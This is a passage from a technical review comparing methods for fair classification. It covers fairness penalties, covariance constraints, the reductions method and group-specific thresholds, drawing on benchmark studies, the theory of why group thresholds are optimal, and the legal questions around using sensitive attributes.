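Two other COMPAS accuracies look too high. The loss-budget version has a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.96, and the covariance-of-errors version has 0.55 and 1.00. Since 55% of people did not reoffend, these figures imply accuracies of about 0.58 and 0.55, rather than the reported 0.65 and 0.61. If the precision and recall are right, the reductions method is clearly more accurate than every version of the covariance constraint on COMPAS.

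The covariance constraint also had an advantage. Islam and colleagues measured what share of decisions change when only a person's group changes. With the covariance constraint, none do, because its models are group-blind. With the reductions method under demographic parity, 16% change on Adult and 24% on COMPAS, so its models must use the sensitive attribute, as they did in the original experiments.

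On German credit, all five fair models had an accuracy of 0.74 or 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the unconstrained model and 0.70 for a constant prediction.

All three methods that enforced demographic parity widened the gap in true positive rates on Adult. The reductions method widened it most, from 0.09 to 0.29. Islam and colleagues found more generally that methods improved the measure they targeted but had unpredictable effects on other measures.

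### Running time and faulty data

Islam and colleagues measured how much time each method added to plain logistic regression, using samples of up to 31,000 records and 10 features from Adult. Postprocessing was generally fastest. The running time of training-time methods grew more with the number of records than with the number of features. For several methods that repair the training data, running time grew more with the number of features, and the growth seemed to be exponential. Some of the fairness datasets have hundreds of features after preprocessing, far more than the 10 tested.

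They then deliberately introduced errors into the COMPAS training data. In one version they swapped some people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions. In another they rescaled the conviction counts and added noise to the ages. In a third they deleted some values of race and of the label, then filled them in with standard software. Each kind of error affected half of the black defendants but only 10% of the others, to imitate records that are less accurate or complete for one group.

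Most methods that act before or during training lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. The target measure stayed within about 5% of its earlier value for methods that aim for demographic parity, but fell by 8 to 20% for methods that aim for equal error rates. This makes sense because the errors distort the labels and predictions from which error rates are computed. Postprocessing was affected mainly by the third kind of error, because it uses race and the label but not the other features.

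The model with the covariance constraint on selection rates lost only 2 to 4% of its accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the model predicted the same outcome for 94% of people. It hardly used the features, so errors in them could do little harm.

Islam and colleagues also trained each method ten times on different random parts of Adult and found little variation, with similar results on the other datasets. This seems to contradict the 2018 finding about brittle methods, but the two studies tested different sets of methods, and neither defined how much variation is a lot. For example, a standard deviation of two points is small compared with the gap on Adult but large compared with the difference between two good methods.

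### Combining methods and counting failures

*Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) tests combinations of AIF360 fairness methods applied to the same model, and ranks the ten best and ten worst for each measure. It does not explain why some combinations work better than others, and suggests trying several settings per method as future work. The choice of settings matters for a method like the prejudice remover, whose default penalty weight in AIF360 is probably too low to have much effect.

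Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 methods to eight decision tasks and tested whether the changes were statistically significant. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, while predictive performance fell significantly in 53%. Both got worse in 25% of cases. The best single method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

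These percentages pool all 17 methods, so they don't show where penalised logistic regression ranks, but they are a useful reference point. If a paper reports that its new penalty improved fairness on every dataset, the penalty did far better than the typical method in an independent test, and the tuning deserves a closer look.

### Penalties in neural networks

Han and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 45,079 training runs that took 14,428 GPU hours. They compared only training-time methods: gap penalties for three fairness criteria, the prejudice remover, HSIC and two adversarial methods. They left out the covariance constraint and the reductions method.

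None of their models is a logistic regression. For tabular data they used a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, although the example code in their appendix has three layers of 512, 256 and 64 neurons. Their prejudice remover is therefore a penalty on a single group-blind network, and its scores are weak evidence of how well the 2012 method performs.

To compare results across datasets, Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and disparity by those of the unpenalised network and plotted all 27,568 runs together. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and disparity. It did especially well on tabular data, but its lead was smaller on images. The plots also include the prejudice remover, but Han and colleagues do not rank it in the text, so the benchmark supports only the claim that HSIC did better.

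Raising the penalty weight generally reduced disparity for the prejudice remover and the other penalties. The exception was the adversarial method that works on the model's predictions, whose results were scattered across the plots and didn't change consistently with its weight. The other adversarial method, LAFTR, had the steadiest fairness scores during training.

The results were different for text data. On a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, changing the penalty weight changed the p%-rule value but not the demographic parity gap. In further tests on images, there was no clear link between network size and fairness for networks with 11.6 to 126.9 million parameters.

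### The FairGround corpus

Most of these studies used Adult, COMPAS or German credit, and their rankings might not hold elsewhere. To test this, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (*Bias Begins with Data*, 2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with a Python package that loads and prepares them uniformly. The datasets range from 118 to 3.2 million records, and nearly 60% come from the United States. Some are variants of one another, with four versions of Bank and ten datasets from the folktables tasks.

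FairGround has 136 scenarios, each a combination of a dataset and a choice of sensitive attributes. Simson and colleagues ran seven methods and an unconstrained logistic regression on every scenario with five random seeds, for 5,440 models in total. The seven methods included the grid-search version of the reductions method but not the prejudice remover, the covariance constraint or exponentiated gradient.

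Grid search, adversarial training and LFR (which learns a new representation of the data) tended to rank well, but none consistently ranked first, and their ranks varied widely between scenarios. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial training often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

In many cases a method changed the score by 0.01 or less compared with plain logistic regression. If several methods hardly differ from the baseline, their order is largely due to chance, so part of the instability in the rankings comes from methods that had no real effect.

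Testing on only a few datasets can also hide cases where a method does well. On the full corpus, each of the seven methods had the smallest gap in error rates on at least one dataset. Only four had the smallest gap on any of Adult, COMPAS and German credit: grid search, LFR, adversarial training and the meta-algorithm by Celis and colleagues.

Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict each method's performance from the properties of the dataset. The property that mattered across all methods was how accurately the other features predict the sensitive attribute. This is unsurprising for group-blind models, whose disparities come from features that predict that attribute. Differences in how often the label is positive mattered for some methods and hardly at all for others.

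Since few researchers can run 136 scenarios, FairGround also offers smaller collections. An algorithm builds them one scenario at a time, adding the scenario where the methods' effects correlate least with their effects on the scenarios already chosen. The smallest collection has five scenarios, including the folktables tasks on public health insurance and employment with race as the sensitive attribute.

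Han and colleagues advise against using these two tasks because an unconstrained model shows almost no gap in selection rates on them. If there is nothing to correct, the measured effects are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything, so the algorithm may favour such datasets. But FairGround's insurance task has 1.1 million records and theirs has 138,554, so the larger version may contain a disparity that the smaller one lacks.

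### Where the studies disagree

The table lists what each study found about the three methods. It omits the two studies that pool or combine methods.

| Study | Prejudice remover | Covariance constraint | Reductions method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | tested; fairness methods sensitive to the split | tested; fairness methods sensitive to the split | left out |
| Jones and colleagues | left out | most accurate fair model in 9 of 16 comparisons | most accurate in 1 of 16 |
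| Kozodoi and colleagues | tested; training-time methods balance profit and fairness well | left out | left out |
| Islam and colleagues | left out as inferior | near parity, but no more accurate than a constant prediction if strict | near parity with higher accuracy, using the sensitive attribute |
| Han and colleagues | tested in a neural network; not ranked | left out | left out |
| Simson and colleagues | left out | left out | grid search often ranks well, but not reliably |

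Jones and colleagues found the covariance constraint strong and the reductions method weak, while Islam and colleagues found the opposite. This is the sharpest conflict between the studies, and much of it comes from the settings. Islam and colleagues ran the capped version of the constraint with covariance close to zero, its strictest setting. Jones and colleagues allowed a covariance of 0.05 and tried a range of loss budgets. Both found the loss-budget version to be a good compromise, so their findings agree more than their rankings do.

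The tolerance explains part of the difference for the reductions method, because most of the range Jones and colleagues tested has no effect. They also required a p%-rule value of only 80%, which logistic regression with a moderate covariance limit can often reach. The reductions method has its clearest advantage at stricter levels of parity.

The prejudice remover has the weakest evidence of the three. Only two of the six studies tested it in its original form or close to it, and neither compared it with the reductions method. The claim that it is inferior is based mostly on older experiments, in which local minima and the mismatch between probabilities and decisions limited its performance.

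### What new papers compare against

The baselines used in recent papers have changed as software has changed. Methods that add a term to a neural network's loss are easy to include in an experiment, while the covariance constraint needs a convex solver and the 2012 prejudice remover needs its own script.

Of the 2026 methods described earlier, FairSplit was compared with an HSIC penalty, and Sakata and Fukuchi's classifier with separate thresholds, YOTO and two methods that need retraining. Monnier and colleagues did not test MIFair against the prejudice remover, the method it extends, so their experiments do not show whether it is an improvement. Comparisons that include the prejudice remover, such as Liu and colleagues' in 2025, apply it as a penalty on a neural network.

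The reductions method remains common in work on tabular data, including *Where to Intervene?* and the 2026 paper by Boubekraoui and colleagues. Penalised logistic regression is now used mainly as the simple model in comparisons of model types, such as *findr*.

Because of this shift, a new method can beat every baseline in its paper without being compared with a well-tuned linear model. This leaves a gap in the evidence on tabular data, because in the 2020 comparison logistic regression with a covariance constraint often beat penalised neural networks and boosted trees at the same fairness requirement. Checking whether it still does takes only one extra experiment.

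## Comparison with group-specific thresholds

The simplest alternative to a fairness penalty is to train the most accurate model available and then give each group its own threshold. Experiments with logistic regression have had mixed results. Group-specific constants outperformed the prejudice remover in Kamishima and colleagues' 2017 tests, while Zafar and colleagues found thresholds slightly less accurate than their constraint on errors. Theory favours thresholds, at least when the decision-maker is allowed to use the sensitive attribute.

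### Treatment disparity and impact disparity

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, adapt the legal notions of disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model has treatment disparity if its decisions formally depend on the group, as with separate thresholds, and impact disparity if outcomes differ between groups. Lipton et al. avoid the legal terms because a model can meet the technical criterion and still violate the law's purpose.

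Some methods use the sensitive attribute in training, but the finished model does not take it as an input. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes, and their main example is the covariance constraint. The standard prejudice remover is not a disparate learning process, because it has separate weights for each group. However, recent benchmarks apply its penalty to group-blind neural networks, which do fit the definition.

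Such methods seem to remove both treatment disparity and impact disparity. Lipton and colleagues argue that these methods lose accuracy unnecessarily and often bring treatment disparity back through other features.

### Why group thresholds are optimal

Let $p$ be a person's true probability of a positive label, given their features and group. Accepting the person is correct with probability $p$, and rejecting them is correct with probability $1 - p$, so accepting rather than rejecting adds $2p - 1$ to the expected number of correct decisions. If a rule must accept a fixed share $q_A$ of group A, it maximises the expected number of correct decisions by accepting the people in that group with the highest $p$, which is equivalent to setting a threshold on $p$. The same holds for group B and its share $q_B$.

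The demographic parity gap and the p%-rule depend only on the acceptance rates $q_A$ and $q_B$. Whichever pair of rates is best under the parity limit, a separate threshold for each group therefore gives the highest accuracy. A group-blind rule with the same rates accepts as many people from each group as the thresholds do. Unless it accepts the same people, it rejects someone in favour of a member of the same group who is less likely to have a positive label.

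If the predicted probabilities for the eight applicants are right, the original decisions have an expected accuracy of 76.8%. Rejecting A2 or A3, or accepting B2 or B3, lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.46 and narrows the gap by 0.25. Two such changes close the gap and lower expected accuracy to 65.3%. Rejecting A1 would narrow the gap by the same amount but reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.76.

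Lipton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that starts from the most accurate decisions and reverses them one at a time, beginning with those that narrow the disparity most per unit of accuracy lost. Under an 80% rule, each acceptance in B reduces the shortfall by 0.25, but each rejection in A reduces it by only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The algorithm therefore accepts B2 and B3 and leaves group A's decisions unchanged.

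In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the result to any degree of parity, to decision-makers with unequal costs, and to other principles of justice, such as helping the worst-off group. They prove that every Pareto-optimal decision rule applies a threshold to the success probability within each group. The Pareto frontier depends on the population, the costs and the fairness measure, so it is the same for every technical method.

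If a decision can harm the person, as a medical treatment with severe side effects harms a healthy patient, the frontier can include threshold rules that accept the people in a group with the lowest success probability rather than the highest. This does not happen for selection rates.

Finding the frontier requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate accurately than each person's probability. Wilms and Heitz connect this to the legal duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives, since the frontier limits how far any rule can reduce disparity at the same level of performance.

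### Thresholds for equal error rates

Equal opportunity also needs only one threshold per group. Equalised odds is harder because the thresholds have to match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups. Hardt and colleagues plot these two rates against each other at every threshold, which gives one ROC curve per group. Fixed thresholds satisfy equalised odds only where the curves meet.

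The curves happen to coincide for the eight applicants. When group A's threshold is raised to 1.5, only A1 and B1 receive loans, and both groups have a true positive rate of 1/2 and a false positive rate of 0. Accuracy stays at 75%.

If the curves meet only at the trivial endpoints, the procedure sets two thresholds for a group. It rejects everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the higher one and decides at random in between. The procedure must worsen the other groups' error rates to match those it can reach for the group that the model predicts worst.

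These optimality results assume true probabilities. For imperfect scores, Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$, where $d$ is the largest difference, over all groups, labels and thresholds, between the shares of people whom the model's score and the ideal score place above the threshold. If $d$ is 0.02 and the loss is the error rate, thresholds could be up to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the best fair rule.

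### How group-blind models use proxies

If other features reveal the group completely, a flexible group-blind model can infer the group and apply any rule a group-aware model could. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat the group-blind model more leniently. They add that a parity constraint gives developers an incentive to include features that predict the group but not the outcome.

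If other features only partly reveal a person's group, the model treats members of the same group differently according to how typical of that group their features are. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) derives the best group-blind classifier under demographic parity, a classifier that depends on each person's probability of belonging to each group.

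The rule by Celis and colleagues has the same form. In the earlier example, someone with an estimated 90% chance of belonging to group B needed a repayment probability above 0.42. A member of B whose estimated chance is only 10% needs one above 0.58. If both people belong to B, the lender would lend to the first at 0.45 and refuse the second at 0.55, although the rule is meant to help their group. Group-specific thresholds never reverse the order of applicants within a group in this way.

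For equal opportunity, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) makes a similar substitution in its formula for a group's true positive rate. The group-aware version uses each person's actual group, and the group-blind version replaces it with the probability that the person belongs to the group, given their features and a positive label.

### Hair length and university admissions

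Lipton and colleagues show the effect in a simulated hiring dataset of 2,000 people. Women have about 5 years of experience on average and men about 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. Women also have longer hair, which had no influence on hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, so they probably swap a group code.)

They then trained a classifier with the covariance constraint, using Zafar and colleagues' code. The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because they had short hair, and several long-haired men gained offers they would not have received on experience alone. As in the earlier example with schooling and hours worked, the constraint made the model offset one feature with another.

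The second study used real applications from about 9,000 people to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had rated almost equal shares of men and women above the bar, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained logistic regression with and without the covariance constraint on half of the data. A third model, trained to predict gender from the other features, did only a little better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.59.

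The constraint changed few decisions, mostly for applicants near the threshold. Of the 43 applicants it newly rejected, five were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. It also admitted men whose features resembled those of female applicants.

The covariance constraint raised the p%-rule value from 71.4% for the unconstrained model to at most 77.6%. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, a negligible difference. Thresholds had a clearer advantage beyond that point, because they could reach nearly 100% with less than one further percentage point of accuracy lost, whereas little gender information was available to the constraint.

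### The five-dataset comparison

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The sensitive attribute was gender for Income (a version of Adult) and Credit, and marital status for the other three. Each p%-rule value in the table is one group's selection rate as a percentage of the other's, so it can exceed 100. The last column gives the p%-rule value that group-specific thresholds reached at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

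| Dataset | Unconstrained: accuracy | p%-rule | Covariance constraint: accuracy | p%-rule | Thresholds: p%-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.85 | 31 | 0.85 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Marketing | 0.89 | 82 | 0.89 | 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit | 0.82 | 88 | 0.74 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Employee attrition | 0.87 | 65 | 0.86 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customer attrition | 0.80 | 49 | 0.79 | 84 | 100.2 |

On Marketing both methods reached parity. On the other four datasets thresholds came much closer to it.

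The size of the lead is doubtful, because the constraint hardly worked on some datasets. On Income it lowered the p%-rule value from 31 to 29, although Lipton and colleagues describe their reported values as the strongest it could reach. Islam and colleagues later reached 95% on Adult with a covariance near zero. On Credit, the constrained model's accuracy was 0.74, lower than the 0.78 from predicting that nobody defaults, so training probably failed.

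Other studies on Adult still support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell by eight points when Islam and colleagues brought the covariance close to zero, and by about two when Kamishima and colleagues used group constants. The two studies prepared the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain a six-point difference.

### Unprocessing

If thresholds are optimal in theory, why have so many papers reported improvements over them? Cruz and Hardt blame two flaws in the comparisons.

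Fairness-regularised models and group-specific thresholds meet different fairness requirements, which affects comparisons of their accuracy. Standard software for equalised odds sets thresholds that make error rates exactly equal across groups, while a penalised model usually leaves a gap, which can make it more accurate. In Zafar and colleagues' 2017 test on COMPAS, for example, the model with constrained errors was more accurate than group-specific thresholds but left larger gaps in error rates.

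The other flaw is that the methods being compared start from different models. If a new method uses a better learner than the group-specific thresholds it is compared with, the learner may account for the whole difference.

Cruz and Hardt solve the second problem by removing the fairness correction from the finished model, which they call unprocessing. For a model with equalised error rates, they choose the threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. If a penalty had only lowered all of group A's scores by a constant and raised all of group B's, unprocessing would undo the shift and recover the original model.

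Ordinary models barely change when each group gets its own best threshold, because they tend to be calibrated within each group, meaning that of the people with a predicted probability of 0.7, about 70% have a positive label. Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold is then the same for every group and depends only on the costs of errors. For a lender who loses 60 on a default and forgoes 10 by refusing a good payer, the best threshold on the predicted probability of repayment is 60/70, or 0.857.

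Their full procedure has five steps:

1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods.
2. Unprocess each model on validation data.
3. Keep the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Set group thresholds on that model's scores again, this time limiting the gaps in true and false positive rates to a tolerance $r$. Repeat for tolerances in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the resulting curve on test data with all the original models.

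The fourth step uses a linear programme to find the best thresholds for any tolerance. Allowing a small tolerance can make randomisation unnecessary. In one example, exact equality required randomisation but a tolerance of 0.05 did not.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt paired four learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions method. Some pairings are impossible, which left 20 combinations, including each learner without a fairness method. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per scenario. The 11 scenarios were the five folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two groups, and a survey of medical spending.

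In every scenario, the most accurate model with group-specific thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level of equalised odds, within 95% confidence intervals. Setting the thresholds required no further training. Once the model's scores are available, solving the linear programme usually takes a few seconds.

However, plain training did not always produce the best starting model. With four racial groups, the most accurate scores came from ordinary boosted trees on two of the five tasks. On two others they came from boosted trees combined with a preprocessing method that removes correlations with the group, and on the fifth from boosted trees trained with grid search. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by finding more accurate scores. They also note that some fairness methods use far more compute than ordinary training, which may itself give them an advantage.

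The study did not include the prejudice remover or the covariance constraint, and it measured only equalised odds, whereas both methods aim at demographic parity. No model based on logistic regression appeared in the close-up plots of the most accurate and fairest models. A penalised logistic regression would therefore probably have lost to boosted trees with thresholds on these datasets, mainly because it is a simpler model. The study did not directly address whether it would also lose to logistic regression with thresholds.

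### When the scores are not good enough

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct cases where correcting a model after training fails badly. In one case, half of all people have a positive label. The sensitive attribute matches the label 90% of the time, and another feature $x$ matches it 80% of the time. The attribute and $x$ are independent given the label.

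The most accurate yes-or-no predictor copies the sensitive attribute and is right 90% of the time. It does not use $x$, so equalising its error rates requires ignoring its output and guessing, which is right half of the time. A predictor that copies $x$ satisfies equalised odds and is right 80% of the time. Training with the hinge loss has the same problem.

Ordinary logistic regression avoids this problem because its scores retain information from both features. In the same example, its predicted probability is 0.97 if both features point to a positive label, 0.69 if only the sensitive attribute does, 0.31 if only $x$ does, and 0.03 if neither does. A threshold of 0.8 for the group whose sensitive attribute points to a positive label and 0.2 for the other group reproduces the predictor that copies $x$.

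Group-specific thresholds can fail again if something forces the model to drop features. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, a strict limit on the size or number of a linear model's weights makes it keep only the sensitive attribute, even though it trains with the squared loss. Thresholds then yield a constant prediction. A logistic regression with a strong sparsity penalty could fail in the same way, and a fairness constraint during training would make it use $x$ instead.

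Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their 11,000 models. They suggest that on tabular data, methods such as boosted trees come close enough to the ideal scores. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical data, their smallest dataset. They call for more work on when thresholds stop being optimal.

### Using the group when making decisions

Institutions often don't collect the group membership that thresholds require, and collecting it raises privacy concerns.

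In some areas the law also forbids using it. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act that bans different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. In the EU, decision-makers have more latitude to correct indirect discrimination.

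A group-blind penalised model complies with the wording of such a ban, but it may behave like a model that breaks it. Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA with a penalty on the squared gap in mean probabilities. For each of 72 pairs of a target and a sensitive attribute, they trained 12 models with increasing penalty weights. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover. In one case, the classifier could recover gender with 98% accuracy.

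They also built a network with two outputs, one for the task and one that guesses the group. A weighted sum of the two outputs matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a copy retrained with a new random seed did. They then replaced each person's group output with a typical value for the other group. For the fairest models, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network. They conclude that such penalties amount to disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many US settings, and they call for legal reform to permit them.

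This evidence comes from photographs, which reveal gender almost perfectly. Tabular data reveals it less well, as the AUC of 0.59 in the admissions study shows. A logistic regression on tabular data therefore treats people less clearly by group, but it relies on weak proxies and so makes more decisions like the rejection of the five women. Lipton and colleagues describe the legal status of treatment disparity as debated, and note that group-blind training fits the reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* fairly well.

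In the same experiments, thresholds were also easier to control. Lohaus and colleagues asked each method to cut the demographic parity gap by 80% on eight tasks. Group thresholds and the two-output network did so on all eight, but the penalty did so on only one. For a 50% cut, the penalty succeeded on five tasks, with accuracy similar to that of the other methods. Lohaus and colleagues tried only 12 penalty weights per task. A finer search might have found more solutions, but each additional weight would have required training another network.

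### When thresholds help and when they harm

Thresholds can also go wrong in ordinary use. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations on seven datasets. The table shows the results for logistic regression with a demographic parity constraint, leaving out a second evaluation on the law school data. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

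| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all racial groups | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| COMPAS, groups with at least 30 test records | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| Folktables income, all racial groups | 0.301 | 0.348 |
| Folktables income, groups with at least 30 test records | 0.301 | 0.114 |
| Law school | 0.329 | 0.011 |
| Pupils' maths grades | 0.212 | 0.010 |
| Medical spending | 0.069 | 0.013 |
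| Lending Club loans | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Agricultural loans | 0.005 | 0.016 |

Across all models, including random forests and boosted trees, group-specific thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 0.05. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before applying a constraint.

Small group sizes help explain the exceptions among the large gaps. The COMPAS test set contains seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision changes the Native American selection rate from 0 to 1. Among groups with at least 30 test records, thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

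The remaining exception was a random forest on the maths grades, where the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had fitted the thresholds on the training data, which random forests fit almost perfectly, so the scores there were a poor guide to the scores of new pupils. With thresholds fitted on data held out from training, the gap fell to 0.007.

The evidence about small gaps is weaker. The four cases come from two loan datasets, and one of the three increases was only 0.001. Still, there is little to gain from correcting a gap of 0.005, and sampling error in the thresholds can easily make the gap larger.

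Narla's reported accuracy losses of up to 0.159 are hard to interpret. The original models used the default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. This change alone can lower ordinary accuracy. It also explains why, on the Lending Club data, the boosted model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% in every income quartile, twice the actual rate. Parity improved because the model flagged far more borrowers in every group.

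Narla did not test any training-time methods, so the results show how to use thresholds well, not whether a penalty would have done better.

### Tests that favour training-time methods

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares the prejudice remover, the reductions method and Cruz and Hardt's threshold software on the same datasets. Its prejudice remover is a penalty on a neural network. On the folktables task about public health insurance, the ranking of the methods depended on whether the model had to output decisions or scores.

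Group-specific thresholds worked best for yes-or-no decisions. The strictest test covered sex, age and race at once and allowed each group's selection rate to differ from the overall rate by at most 10%. Thresholds met this limit with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a model without a fairness method. The reductions method met it with 49.6% accuracy, and the prejudice remover did not meet it at any penalty weight tried.

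The penalty was clearly better for scores. With a two-valued sensitive attribute, the prejudice remover had an AUC of 81.2%, the same as without a penalty, while thresholds had 69.5%. With several attributes at once, the prejudice remover had 79.2% and thresholds 68.0%. Thresholds had lower AUCs because they produce only decisions, which rank people much more coarsely than scores. They would be of little use to someone who needs a score, such as a loan officer who weighs it against other information. Adding a constant to each group's scores, or matching the groups' score distributions as Feng and colleagues do, also yields scores, but the benchmark did not include these methods.

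Defrance and colleagues also tested what happens when the labels are biased. They used a dataset of 856 pupils with two sets of labels: people's predictions of each pupil's results, and the actual results. They trained the models on the predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions did worse on the actual results. Group-specific thresholds are optimal for accuracy on the recorded labels, which doesn't guarantee that they are optimal when those labels are biased. However, the dataset is small, and few others have two sets of labels.

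In its tests on synthetic records, *Where to Intervene?* also found that postprocessing reduced disparity more than exponentiated gradient but kept less of the model's usefulness, so neither method was clearly better. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* combined a training-time method with postprocessing on two tabular datasets. The combination's results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone, with slight improvements in some cases.

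### Choosing between them

Group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model are the better choice when the output is a yes-or-no decision and both the law and the data allow the use of the sensitive attribute. They have the strongest theoretical support, need only one trained model and let the user change the permitted gap later. The user should fit them on held-out data, merge or set aside very small groups, and use the same accuracy measure before and after the correction.

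Thresholds may also be the only option for institutions that buy a model from a vendor, since they usually can't retrain it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, simulated this situation with a model that flags students at risk of dropping out, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. The six methods they tested for correcting the model's output moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the code identified disadvantaged groups by their size. A single parity figure can hide such a mistake, but checking each group's errors would reveal it.

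A penalty or constraint is the better choice if the decision-maker is not allowed to use group membership or does not know it. For tabular data with one or two sensitive attributes, the covariance constraint is a reasonable first method, provided that the user checks the actual selection rates. Accuracy usually falls more than with thresholds, and some members of the disadvantaged group may be worse off. The user can identify them by comparing the decisions with those of the unconstrained model. If the remaining features identify the group almost perfectly, as photographs do, leaving group membership out of the decision offers less legal protection than it appears to.

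Training-time methods also suit users who need fair scores, and models with too few features for a correction after training to work. If the model's gap is already small, and the groups are large enough to measure it, leaving the model unchanged and continuing to monitor it is safest.
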